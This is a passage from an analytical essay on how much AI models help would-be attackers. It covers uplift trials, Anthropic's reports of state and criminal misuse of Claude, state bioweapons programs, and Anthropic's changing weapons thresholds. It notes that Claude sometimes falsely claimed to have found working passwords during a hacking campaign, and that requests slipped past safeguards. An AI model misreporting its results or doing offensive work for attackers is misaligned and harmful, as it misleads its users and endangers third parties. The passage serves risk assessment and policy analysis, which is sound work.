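| Other | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The trial result applies to the second row, where raising the share from 1 to 11 percent increases the number of graduates who could make a virus from 200,000 to 2.2 million. Righetti also assumes increases in the other two rows, which a trial with graduates would not measure. After allowing for practical obstacles, Righetti estimates that the number of people who could carry out the work rises from 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase.

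Righetti gives each attack a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people, and puts the likely death toll of such an epidemic at about 2.5 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1 percent, because most of the newly capable people lack doctorates, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try. The published totals come from simulations over wide ranges, so multiplying the central estimates reproduces them only roughly.

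The weakest assumption is the share of people who would try to start an epidemic, for which Righetti rates the evidence as low. The evidence on how many people could make a virus is also poor, but better trials can improve it, whereas no trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. The other factors are multiplied by this share, so an estimate ten times too high makes the final risk ten times too high.

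Righetti's figures also assume that AI doubles the rate of attempts among capable people without doctorates. If that rate stayed the same, the yearly chance with AI would be 40 to 50 percent lower, by a rough calculation from the table. Nearly half of the estimated risk depends on a change in motivation that uplift trials do not measure. The assumption is plausible, because people may be more willing to start something they think they can finish. But even if a laboratory trial measured skill accurately, the risk estimate could still be far off.

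Existing trials are hard to use in this calculation. Anthropic's 63 percent is a score for a written plan, so it cannot be used as the share of graduates who could make a virus. Anthropic warns that its results are hard to convert into real risk, partly because it does not know how skilled attackers would be and experts disagree about tacit knowledge. Active Site's trial is closer to what Righetti had in mind, though its tasks were simpler and separate from one another. Its results gave no evidence that AI had raised success by ten points, but they are compatible with an increase slightly above that, so they do not rule out that the models of mid-2025 had already reached Righetti's threshold.

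### Old models and willing volunteers

Laboratory trials take so long that their results describe old models. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and it did not repeat its planning trial on that model. The company explained that it applies stronger safeguards to its most capable models anyway, and reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, but it produces little evidence about how much the best models help.

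Anthropic later ran a trial with stronger models. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which the control group scored 27 percent and the best group with that model scored 68 percent, or 2.5 times as much. The ratio for Opus 4 a year earlier was almost the same, but the tasks differed, so the match means little. Within the later trial, the plans of participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Active Site's result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, especially because wrong DNA sequences from the models were one of the problems that held its participants back. Improving the models can fix errors like that more easily than it can give people the skill to handle cells.

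The participants' task was also harder than an attacker's in some ways and easier in others. Active Site's volunteers could not study outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, while an attacker could do both and keep going for years. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy suspicious materials or hide from the police. Righetti estimates from past plots and expert surveys that, of the attackers who would spend a month on a project, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. An eight-week trial may therefore be about the right length for a typical attacker but far too short for the few who persist, such as Aum's leaders.

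The choice of participants also determines which baseline a trial can test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that results are sensitive to who takes part and what resources they have. Amazon's biological trial required participants to have taken at least one college course in a relevant subject and excluded anyone with a biology degree. Its hypothetical attacker worked alone with $7,500. Gupta and colleagues excluded more skilled people, reasoning that they could plan or carry out an attack without a model.

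Aum's history contradicts that reasoning. Seiichi Endo's graduate training would probably have excluded him from the trial, yet his biological weapons never killed anyone. People like him may gain the most from a model, because they can recognize a useful answer and act on it but lack the experience to succeed alone. Similarly, Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can catch a model's mistakes and ask better questions than novices. A trial restricted to novices could find little uplift even if the same model would bring a small, skilled group much closer to a working weapon.

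### A control group with AI

Active Site blocked AI for its control group, so its trial measured how much AI helps beyond internet access. Most people in 2026 can already use some AI model, and a company deciding whether to release a new one may want to know only how much it adds to existing models. Both measurements are legitimate, but they can give very different results.

Anthropic's own scores show how much the result depends on the baseline. The group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, but only 1.5 times as high as the group using Sonnet 4 (63 percent compared with 42). If Sonnet 4 had been the baseline, Opus 4 would have been far below a limit of 2.8, even though its users would have written the same plans.

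Repeated comparisons of this kind can hide a large total increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices score 25 percent with the internet alone and that each new model raises the score by half. After three releases they would score about 84 percent. Each release would stay under a limit of 2.8 times the previous score, but the three together would raise the score to 3.4 times the original.

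A recent trial used another AI model as its baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open models, describes giving 20 people without scientific degrees five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. No group used only the internet. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, and more than half of each group scored zero.

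Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial supports the narrower claim that Beam probably does not help them more than Kimi K3 does. Scores could not go below zero, so the low averages also limit how much either model could have raised participants' scores above what they would have been without it. But one person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85 percent of the group's combined points. Ten people are too few to tell whether this person was unusually able or whether one novice in ten would do as well. If one in ten would, the typical score of zero would be a poor guide to the danger, because an attack needs only one person who succeeds.

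## States, rebels and criminals using AI models in 2025 and 2026

Uplift trials measure what volunteers can do with a model, but they don't show who actually uses models to cause harm. AI companies are better placed to observe this because they can investigate suspicious accounts. Of two detailed reports from Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a single operation, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the users in these reports were professionals, and several apparently worked for governments, whereas most company thresholds concern people with much less skill.

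### What an AI company can see

Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse. The number of cases therefore can't show how common misuse is, or whether states misuse models more than criminals do.

In its cyber cases, the company defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and judges this by speed, scale and depth. There is no control group, so investigators compare what they saw with their own estimate of what the attacker could have done without AI. That estimate is probably reasonable for hacking, because investigators have seen many attacks from before AI, but it is harder to trust for weapons research, where they have few earlier cases.

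Anthropic also sees only what people do with its own model, Claude. One China-based weapons researcher in the 2026 cases was running another model on an internal network at the same time. Such a user may seem to get little help because most of the work happens elsewhere, or may seem to depend on Claude because Anthropic can't see the user's colleagues. The company also rarely learns what happened afterward, such as whether a spy agency used stolen files.

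Other companies have published some related evidence. Microsoft described one of the Russian hackers' methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. New York Times reporter Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that some of Anthropic's surveillance cases resemble earlier disclosures by other AI companies. But Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has publicly shared evidence of possible weapons-related misuse in biology, so the public has to rely on a company with an interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works. Anthropic also had reason to keep quiet, since several cases show its safeguards failing.

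### A Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its tool for having its Claude model write and run software, against about 30 organizations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, with "high confidence" according to a trade news report, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

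People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting into a system, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database's contents, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

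Uplift is different from the model's share of the work. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work on each operation, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the hackers had to check Claude's results. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The estimate also does not show whether Claude let the group reach targets that it could not have reached with more staff.

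This is still evidence that a state with professional hackers can benefit from a model. Smeets considers people the most important resource of a cyber command, and the Chinese group used Claude to save its hackers' time. The group relied mostly on ordinary security-testing programs that anyone can obtain. Anthropic therefore predicted that less experienced groups would soon be able to run similar campaigns.

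### Russian spies, data thieves and a lone activist

Ten months later, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. One case involved Russian-speaking hackers whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence.

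These hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They were especially interested in military drones. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days, they worked out how the system was built and who supplied its parts, and learned details of an unannounced product. They also broke into a North African government agency and took more than 300,000 identity records.

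The hackers used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also had it rewrite their malware whenever security products started to recognize it. Detection used to force attackers to stop and rebuild their tools, which took time and money. Anthropic argues that AI shifts this burden to defenders, though it adds that attackers can outpace them this way "at least in theory".

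ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates, who worked separately with their own tools. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held records on tens of millions of passengers. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In another breach, the attacker went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

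In a third case, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organizations and research institutes in the spring of 2026. The activist went after 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. Anthropic says one person built the entire service.

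### Whether AI has closed the gap between states and individuals

Anthropic concludes from these cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individual attackers. Elsewhere in the report, it goes further and argues that the two now differ mainly in intent, since both have access to the same advanced capabilities. If that were true, current models would already fail the state-as-ceiling test for cyber attacks.

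The evidence for the narrower claim about labor is good. One activist got into 14 organizations, processed the stolen data and built a search service from it within a few months. Anthropic judges that campaigns like this would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. This is plausible, though nobody can test what the activist would have managed without AI. The attackers also got tools easily, because anyone can download software that coordinates AI agents to carry out an attack.

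Individuals and criminals could do great harm before AI. The student who wrote the ILOVEYOU worm caused billions of dollars of damage in 2000, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Some of the apparent gain from AI may be what such people would have managed anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that the attacks used familiar methods and that AI mainly made them cheaper and faster.

The groups also differed in how selective they were, which is Smeets's distinction between stealing any handbag and stealing a particular one. The ShinyHunters affiliates searched the internet for whatever they could get into, so they could fail against most targets and still succeed. The Russian group wanted particular officials and particular drone technology. To reach some of its targets, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi and looked for guests connected with Ukraine. The activist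 also chose specific targets, but they were party websites, which are probably easier to get into than a defense ministry. None of these cases shows a lone operator succeeding against targets that a state intelligence service finds difficult.

These cases also all involve stealing information. The closest to sabotage was a claim by ShinyHunters affiliates that they could control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes. Stuxnet required nuclear scientists, a human agent and centrifuges for practice, and nothing in these cases suggests that a model can supply those. In March 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence still told Congress that states posed "a risk broader in scope" than terrorist groups (Gabbard, 2026). Her comparison covered conventional weapons as well as cyber, so it is only weak evidence about hacking.

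States use the same models, so the gap between them and lone attackers also depends on how much states gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state team can do 50 units of work in a month and a lone attacker can do one. If AI doubles the team's output to 100 and raises the individual's tenfold to 10, the ratio between them falls from 50 to 10, but the difference grows from 49 units to 90. A defender who worries about the number of capable attackers would notice the individual's gain, while a government facing the state team would have to deal with twice as much output from it.

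AI has probably closed much of the labor gap between states and individuals in large-scale data theft, but the cases do not support the claim that intent is the only remaining difference between them.

Cases from 2025 and 2026 show that it has become harder to tell state hackers from non-state ones. Anthropic investigated a group in the Chinese city of Changsha that targeted about 50 organizations and looked for unknown flaws in security products. One of its automated projects found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also collected foreign military documents that would interest Chinese intelligence. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Investigators who assumed that only a government could do such work might have classified the students as a state team. Historical records that sort attackers by apparent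 skill will therefore become less reliable as a baseline.

### Rocket engineers in northern Yemen

Anthropic also reported six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In Yemen, a small team was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. They used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop the programs that steer a rocket and keep it stable. The team ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

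Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests but let others through. The team test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, since within hours the engineers asked Claude to help explain what went wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the team ever fielded a working weapon. By the time Anthropic banned their accounts, the engineers had built simulation software that they could use without Claude.

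The failed test is only weak evidence that the model was of little use. Early rocket tests often fail, and nobody outside the team knows whether the software caused this failure. A model that helps engineers understand a failure within hours could matter more than one that writes good code the first time, because they could test again sooner. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons makers had nobody outside the group whom they could safely ask about their failures.

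It is also unclear what the Yemeni team would have done without Claude. Anthropic says people in its weapons development cases already had the relevant hardware and knew how to use it. If the team could also have got help from foreign specialists in guidance software, Claude saved it some time and inconvenience, but otherwise Claude filled a gap that might have stopped the project.

Anthropic does not name the group behind the work, but Volz writes that the context makes clear it is the Houthi movement. The Houthis control Yemen's capital and much of the north, collect taxes, and have an army and Iran's support, but most governments do not recognize them as Yemen's government. They were firing long-range missiles at Israel before this case, so their baseline is well above a terrorist cell's.

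If Volz is right about who was behind the work, the Yemeni team belongs closer to a small state program than to Aum. The Houthis are probably a non-state armed group in legal terms, but a group's resources matter more than its legal recognition when measuring what a model adds. The team had rocket hardware and a place to launch it, and unlike Aum, it had little reason to fear a police raid.

Whether an evaluator classifies the Houthis as a state affects which test they would use to detect the gain from AI. An evaluator who calls them a state would apply the recipient test and ask how much faster the missile program became. One who calls them a non-state group would apply the ceiling test and might conclude, from the same engineers and software, that AI was helping terrorists build ballistic missiles. An evaluator could avoid the problem by listing what the group already has, such as money,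 territory, hardware and foreign suppliers, and measuring what the model adds.

One of the Russian cases is equally hard to classify. A small freelance team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones and loaded some of it onto real electronics. Anthropic judged that the team was not part of the Russian state, but its members claimed to have money from the defense ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify that claim.

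The Chinese cases are clearer examples of AI helping people who work for or with a military. A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defense manufacturer had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, criticize it in the role of a hostile expert, and improve it over many rounds. Another user, with links to Chinese military research institutions, built about 16 software modules for planning attacks on radar and air defenses, and during the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Both users had access to specialists and used the model for work that specialists normally do.

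### Five cases in biology

The biology cases involved working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All five projects were *dual-use*, meaning the same work could help develop a medicine or a weapon. The table lists each project's general subject and the help the model provided.

| Subject | Setting | What Claude contributed |
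|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Apparently civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute | Safeguards blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu | A researcher at a credible institution outside the United States | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks, using older and weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour |
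| Animal venoms | A state-supported program with a stated medical purpose | A catalog of venom toxins and software for designing related molecules |
| Toxins from several sources | A national public research program | Help with computer-based redesign and quarterly progress reports |

The amount of help varied widely. Anthropic describes its models' contribution to the bird flu project as mainly clerical help with analyzing data and developing and designing studies. Designing a study seems like more than clerical work, but the company's main point is that Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 could not do expert-level biology. Anthropic's safeguards had kept the researcher from using stronger models for this work.

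The orthopoxvirus grant application is the best evidence of what a newer model can do for a specialist. A user had Claude Opus 5 write the main hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the backup plans, which might have taken a scientist weeks. But the research itself could take years, and Anthropic does not report whether the proposal was good, whether anyone funded it, or whether the laboratory did the work. The hour spent on the application therefore shows only how much writing time the model saved, which may be a small part of the project's total time.

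In the venom and toxin projects, the model helped with computational research, which is closer to the substance of the work than paperwork is. This agrees with the uplift trials, where AI helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory ones. Anthropic's safeguards allowed most of this research because the company had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules that might become medicines.

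### Two readings of the same evidence

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, reviewed the findings before publication. He told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic made a much weaker claim, saying only that some of the research could support weapons development. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but he still found it concerning that a military institution was involved.

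Several details support Weber's suspicion. The chikungunya researchers planned to work at a military institute. In the toxin project, the scientist told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Scientists in all five cases used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. But military institutes also do medical research, scientists protect unpublished results, and someone in a country without access to Claude has an ordinary reason to hide their location. These details justify an investigation, but they are far from showing that the five scientists were developing weapons.

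Anthropic suggests that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work, and gives Biopreparat as an example. The company says most Biopreparat researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that scientists in the secret laboratories knew the work was for weapons. The comparison is still somewhat useful, because a scientist's explanation of their work can be sincere but incomplete.

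The five cases were chosen because they looked worrying, so they are poor evidence about what state-linked biologists usually do with a model. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic did not say how many.

None of Anthropic's five cases involves a terrorist or a novice, but such people may still be trying. Anthropic published the cases it found most informative, and models usually refuse a novice who openly asks for a weapon. The company regards openly stated bad intentions as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated. Its cases show that experts use models for dual-use research, but not how many novices try to get help with weapons.

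### Which states are said to have biological weapons programs

If AI can help state weapons programs, it matters which states have them. The main public list is in the U.S. State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025). The April 2025 edition was still the latest in February 2026, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. It covers events in 2024, before any of Anthropic's cases.

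The report makes different accusations against four countries:

- **Russia** has an offensive biological weapons program, which it inherited from the Soviet Union and continued to develop.
- **North Korea** has a dedicated national program, has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, and can genetically engineer organisms.
- **Iran** has not given up its intention to research biological weapons, and could use civilian and defensive research to make them if its leaders ordered it. The United States does not know whether they have asked for this option.
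- **China** had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. The United States cannot tell whether China eliminated it, and is concerned about more recent military research on toxins.

In its public report, the U.S. State Department makes a weaker claim about China than about Russia and North Korea. Weber made a stronger claim about China, telling Volz that all three countries "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons". Weber may know more than the public version contains, but a reader without access to secret evidence has reason to use the more cautious wording.

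The public evidence is thin even for Russia. The U.S. State Department points to the renovation of a former Soviet weapons institute near Moscow and to decades of incomplete declarations. Both are suspicious, but outsiders cannot tell from them what Russia's program can do. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed an earlier edition of the department's report for its "lack of any conclusive evidence". *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China has always supported a complete ban on weapons of mass destruction. Official denials are also weak evidence, since the Soviet Union signed the same convention while it was expanding its program.

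The U.S. State Department mentions AI only in its entry on China. It judges that China is "probably" able to use publicly available AI tools in work related to biological weapons, and probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. The judgment about AI tools does not establish that China has used them in this way or that they would make much difference.

### Whether states with experts have little to gain

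Evaluators who leave states out of their thresholds often assume that a government with its own experts would gain little from a model. This is reasonable if the model only repeats what those experts already know, as when it explains basic virology to a Russian virologist.

But experts' time is limited, and a model can save it. The Chinese and Russian hackers already knew how to break into networks, and they still used Claude for most of the work or at every stage. The Chinese defense researchers used it to write code and criticize their drafts. The assumption is wrong in hacking, where states compete for skilled people and the model can do the work itself. Specialists in conventional weapons found the model useful enough to keep using it, though none of the cases shows that a weapon became better or arrived sooner.

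A state can also make better use of the same advice. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that AI first reduces the information barriers to misuse, while laboratories, trained staff and special equipment remain obstacles, though weakening ones. A state program already has the laboratories and staff. In an invented example, success requires both a sound plan and good laboratory work. A small group has a 10 percent chance of producing the plan and a 5 percent chance of carrying it out, while a state's chances are 70 and 80 percent. A model raises the chance of a sound plan to 50 percent for the group and 80 percent for the state. The state's overall chance rises eight percentage points, from 56 to 64 percent, and the group's rises only two, from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, even though the model improved the group's planning much more.

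The real numbers for biology are unknown. Anthropic says tests showed its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer say this with confidence about its newest models. The five cases show that scientists with state support want to use these models and sometimes get substantial help with planning and analysis, but not how much faster or better the research became. This suggests that the assumption is unproven in biology and was more defensible in 2025 than it is now.

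Better AI tools would not by themselves give a government a reason to build biological weapons. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, summarizes an article in which Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that fears of a biological arms race are exaggerated. In their view, states have struggled to find good military uses for these weapons and would suffer politically for having them. The Soviet program fits the first point, since it worked for decades on weapons the country never used. But Cross and Carus mainly discuss whether states will start new programs, and a government that has already decided to have one could still use AI to improve it.

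AI might also help a state hide a program. The Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University warned in December 2025 that states and other groups could use AI to obscure or get around compliance checks under the Biological Weapons Convention. Without inspections, outsiders depend heavily on declarations, publications and other indirect signs. Tests of scientific ability would not measure this kind of help.

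States also differ in how many experts they have. Russia inherited many from the Soviet program. The U.S. State Department says North Korea improves its abilities by working with foreign scientists and buying equipment abroad. A model could replace some of the foreign advice but not the equipment. Iraq's program, with about a hundred people, might have gained even more from a competent adviser. Evaluators who assume that states already have enough experts are probably thinking of Russia or the United States. The assumption is much weaker for a government with a small program and few people to ask.

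## Anthropic's weapons thresholds: from state programs to scarce experts

Whether a safety framework counts a model's help to a small state program depends on which actor its threshold names. Anthropic has two weapons thresholds and changed the actor in the upper one twice in fourteen months. The upper threshold originally covered models that could help state programs, and it now covers models that can take the place of a rare expert.

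### Four wordings

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and added capability thresholds in October 2024. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the thresholds, describes one for models that can "meaningfully assist" people with a basic technical background in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is the lower threshold, and the group of people it refers to has not changed.

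Anthropic added the upper threshold in version 2.1 of its policy, on March 31, 2025. It concerned substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic (2026) says on its page of policy updates that it wanted to clarify which abilities would need safeguards beyond ASL-3. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and ASL-3 is the stronger of the two sets of safeguards the company uses. Anthropic does not explain on that page why it chose state programs.

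Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, from February 24, 2026. The upper threshold now covered significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", for weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons. It explained in its February risk report that materials are the main obstacle to those weapons, while knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more. Amazon's trial gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because only the help with radiological weapons met the researchers' standard, but a planner might still have failed to get the materials.

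The current wording dates from version 3.3 of May 26, 2026, and version 3.4 kept it in July. A model crosses the upper threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. With the model, this team could complete the entire project, from design to use, without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred.

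| Threshold | Who uses the model | What they lack | How bad the harm must be | What would show a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, since October 2024 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Expertise in known weapons | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" (2026 wording) | Trials against a control group, expert questioning, virology tests |
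| Upper, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs | Nothing specific | No level in the company's summary | No fixed test; the company had to argue that a model was far from the threshold |
| Upper, February 2026 | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams | Nothing specific | Far beyond COVID-19 | No fixed test; the company used biology tests, trials with experts and expert questioning |
| Upper, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | A world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Evidence that the team could do the whole project with the model in place of the specialist |

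Anthropic said it made the May change "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic described the change as a clarification and not a change of substance. Anthropic gave that description in its report on Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the new wording took effect.

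### What became easier to cross, and what harder

Replacing state programs with expert-backed teams made the upper threshold easier to cross, because the new wording covered more actors. South Africa's $30 million program would fit either wording, but a sect with Aum Shinrikyo's money and better scientists would fit only the new one.

The harm requirement in version 3.0 had a much larger effect in the other direction, changing the upper threshold from a test of who receives help into something closer to a test for new harm. Under the 2025 wording, a model that let a state produce a familiar agent in half the time could have crossed the threshold. From February 2026, it could do so only if the weapon might also do far more damage than the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19, and no weapons program has ever caused close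 to that many.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold to require less harm but more help from the model. In an invented example, a team has a 1 percent chance of success alone, 20 percent with a leading specialist and 8 percent with the model. The model makes success eight times as likely, which most people would call significant help, but it helps much less than the specialist would, so it does not cross the new threshold. A model that matched the specialist at design but was useless at every later stage would not cross it either. The May wording also makes crossing easier by comparing against a world that has only the AI models of 2023, so newer models do not raise the baseline.

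The new wording also changes which states count. A large program that already employs leading specialists doesn't need a model to replace them, so a model that only speeds up its work falls outside the threshold. A small program without such specialists can count as a well-resourced team. Focusing on small programs makes sense if expertise is what they lack, but a large program might still use a model to save its experts' time, as state hackers have done.

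Neither threshold clearly covers skilled people who want a known weapon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic presumes well-resourced groups could make known weapons anyway, so AI would not change much for them. thezvi replies that making the task a lot easier still matters, and Aum's failures with known agents support this reply. But in practice, safeguards meant for novices also block many requests from skilled people like Endo.

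The word "catastrophic" makes both thresholds harder to cross than they first appear. Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning rather than the legal standard of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. The Tokyo subway attack would fall far short of that. Chemical weapons also fit the upper threshold poorly. Anthropic expects that chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic levels, so a single chemical weapon as harmful as COVID-19 is hard to imagine.

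### The judgments of February 2026

Anthropic's February risk report concluded, with high uncertainty, that its ASL-3 models might already have crossed the lower threshold. Besides the planning trial with novices, the report relied on several tests of knowledge and skill. On two long virology tasks, the best scores among these models were 0.89 and 0.91, above the company's limit of 0.8. On a virology test that uses images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent and human experts scored 22 percent. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the older Claude Opus 4 for three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of obtaining a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

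The company still rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", mainly because it believed its safeguards would keep people from getting sustained help.

For the upper threshold, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. The automated tests gave that argument little support:

| Test | Model | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions about harmless organisms | 60% | 14% (people with PhDs) |
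| Processing genetic data | 73% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62% (experts) |
| Difficult analysis of biological data | 62% | 57% |

The evidence for a negative answer came mostly from work with people. In one trial, PhD-level scientists used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would count against the model being dangerous. In another exercise, specialists discussed new biological threats with the model for two days. They found that it made research faster and broader but invented citations and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

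Giving more weight to the human evidence was sensible, because a high score on short questions does not show that a model can guide a long project. But the trial involved reconstructing a virus, so it is indirect evidence about inventing a new weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out which kinds of help would matter most. It rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty.

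### The August report

By the next risk report, the case that the models lacked the ability had weakened. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, Anthropic wrote that the model did not cross the upper threshold but that this was "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report repeated the position that the company's models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

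Three months earlier, the threshold had been the ability to "significantly help" such actors. Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that its models fell short of that part of the old wording. It could still have relied on the harm requirement, because significant help with weapons work in general is not the same as help with something far worse than COVID-19. The May change was therefore more than a "clarification", though it is unclear whether it altered the result.

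thezvi thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario and worries about Anthropic looking only at that one. A team might need a single piece of specific knowledge, for example, and have good judgment of its own. Anthropic had pointed to its models' poor strategic judgment as a reason for doubting that a brief exchange would help an attacker much, and thezvi answers that the attacker's problem may not be strategic at all.

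The August report also roughly estimated the danger from new weapons. According to thezvi, it gives each threat actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade of being used or escaping. Multiplied together, these figures give a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. Ten such actors would give the overall range that thezvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

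thezvi considers the inputs too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. The Sverdlovsk accident supports that objection. The objection to the chance of an attempt is less certain. The US government says that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programs, but a state can have such a program without trying to make something worse than COVID-19.

Even with Anthropic's figures, a "low" risk can mean many expected deaths. One chance in 50 per decade is about 0.2 percent a year. With a death toll of 7 to 13 million, that is 14,000 to 26,000 expected deaths a year, about the same as Righetti's estimate for epidemics started by individuals and small groups with AI. Anthropic's figures also cover the total risk, so they don't show how much of it a model adds.

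### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's main safeguard against weapons requests is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The August report disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on the platforms where outside workers rate and test the company's models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, hired by outside vendors, had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the novices in the lower threshold. Logging was also off, so no reviewer saw the dangerous requests that the classifiers would have caught.

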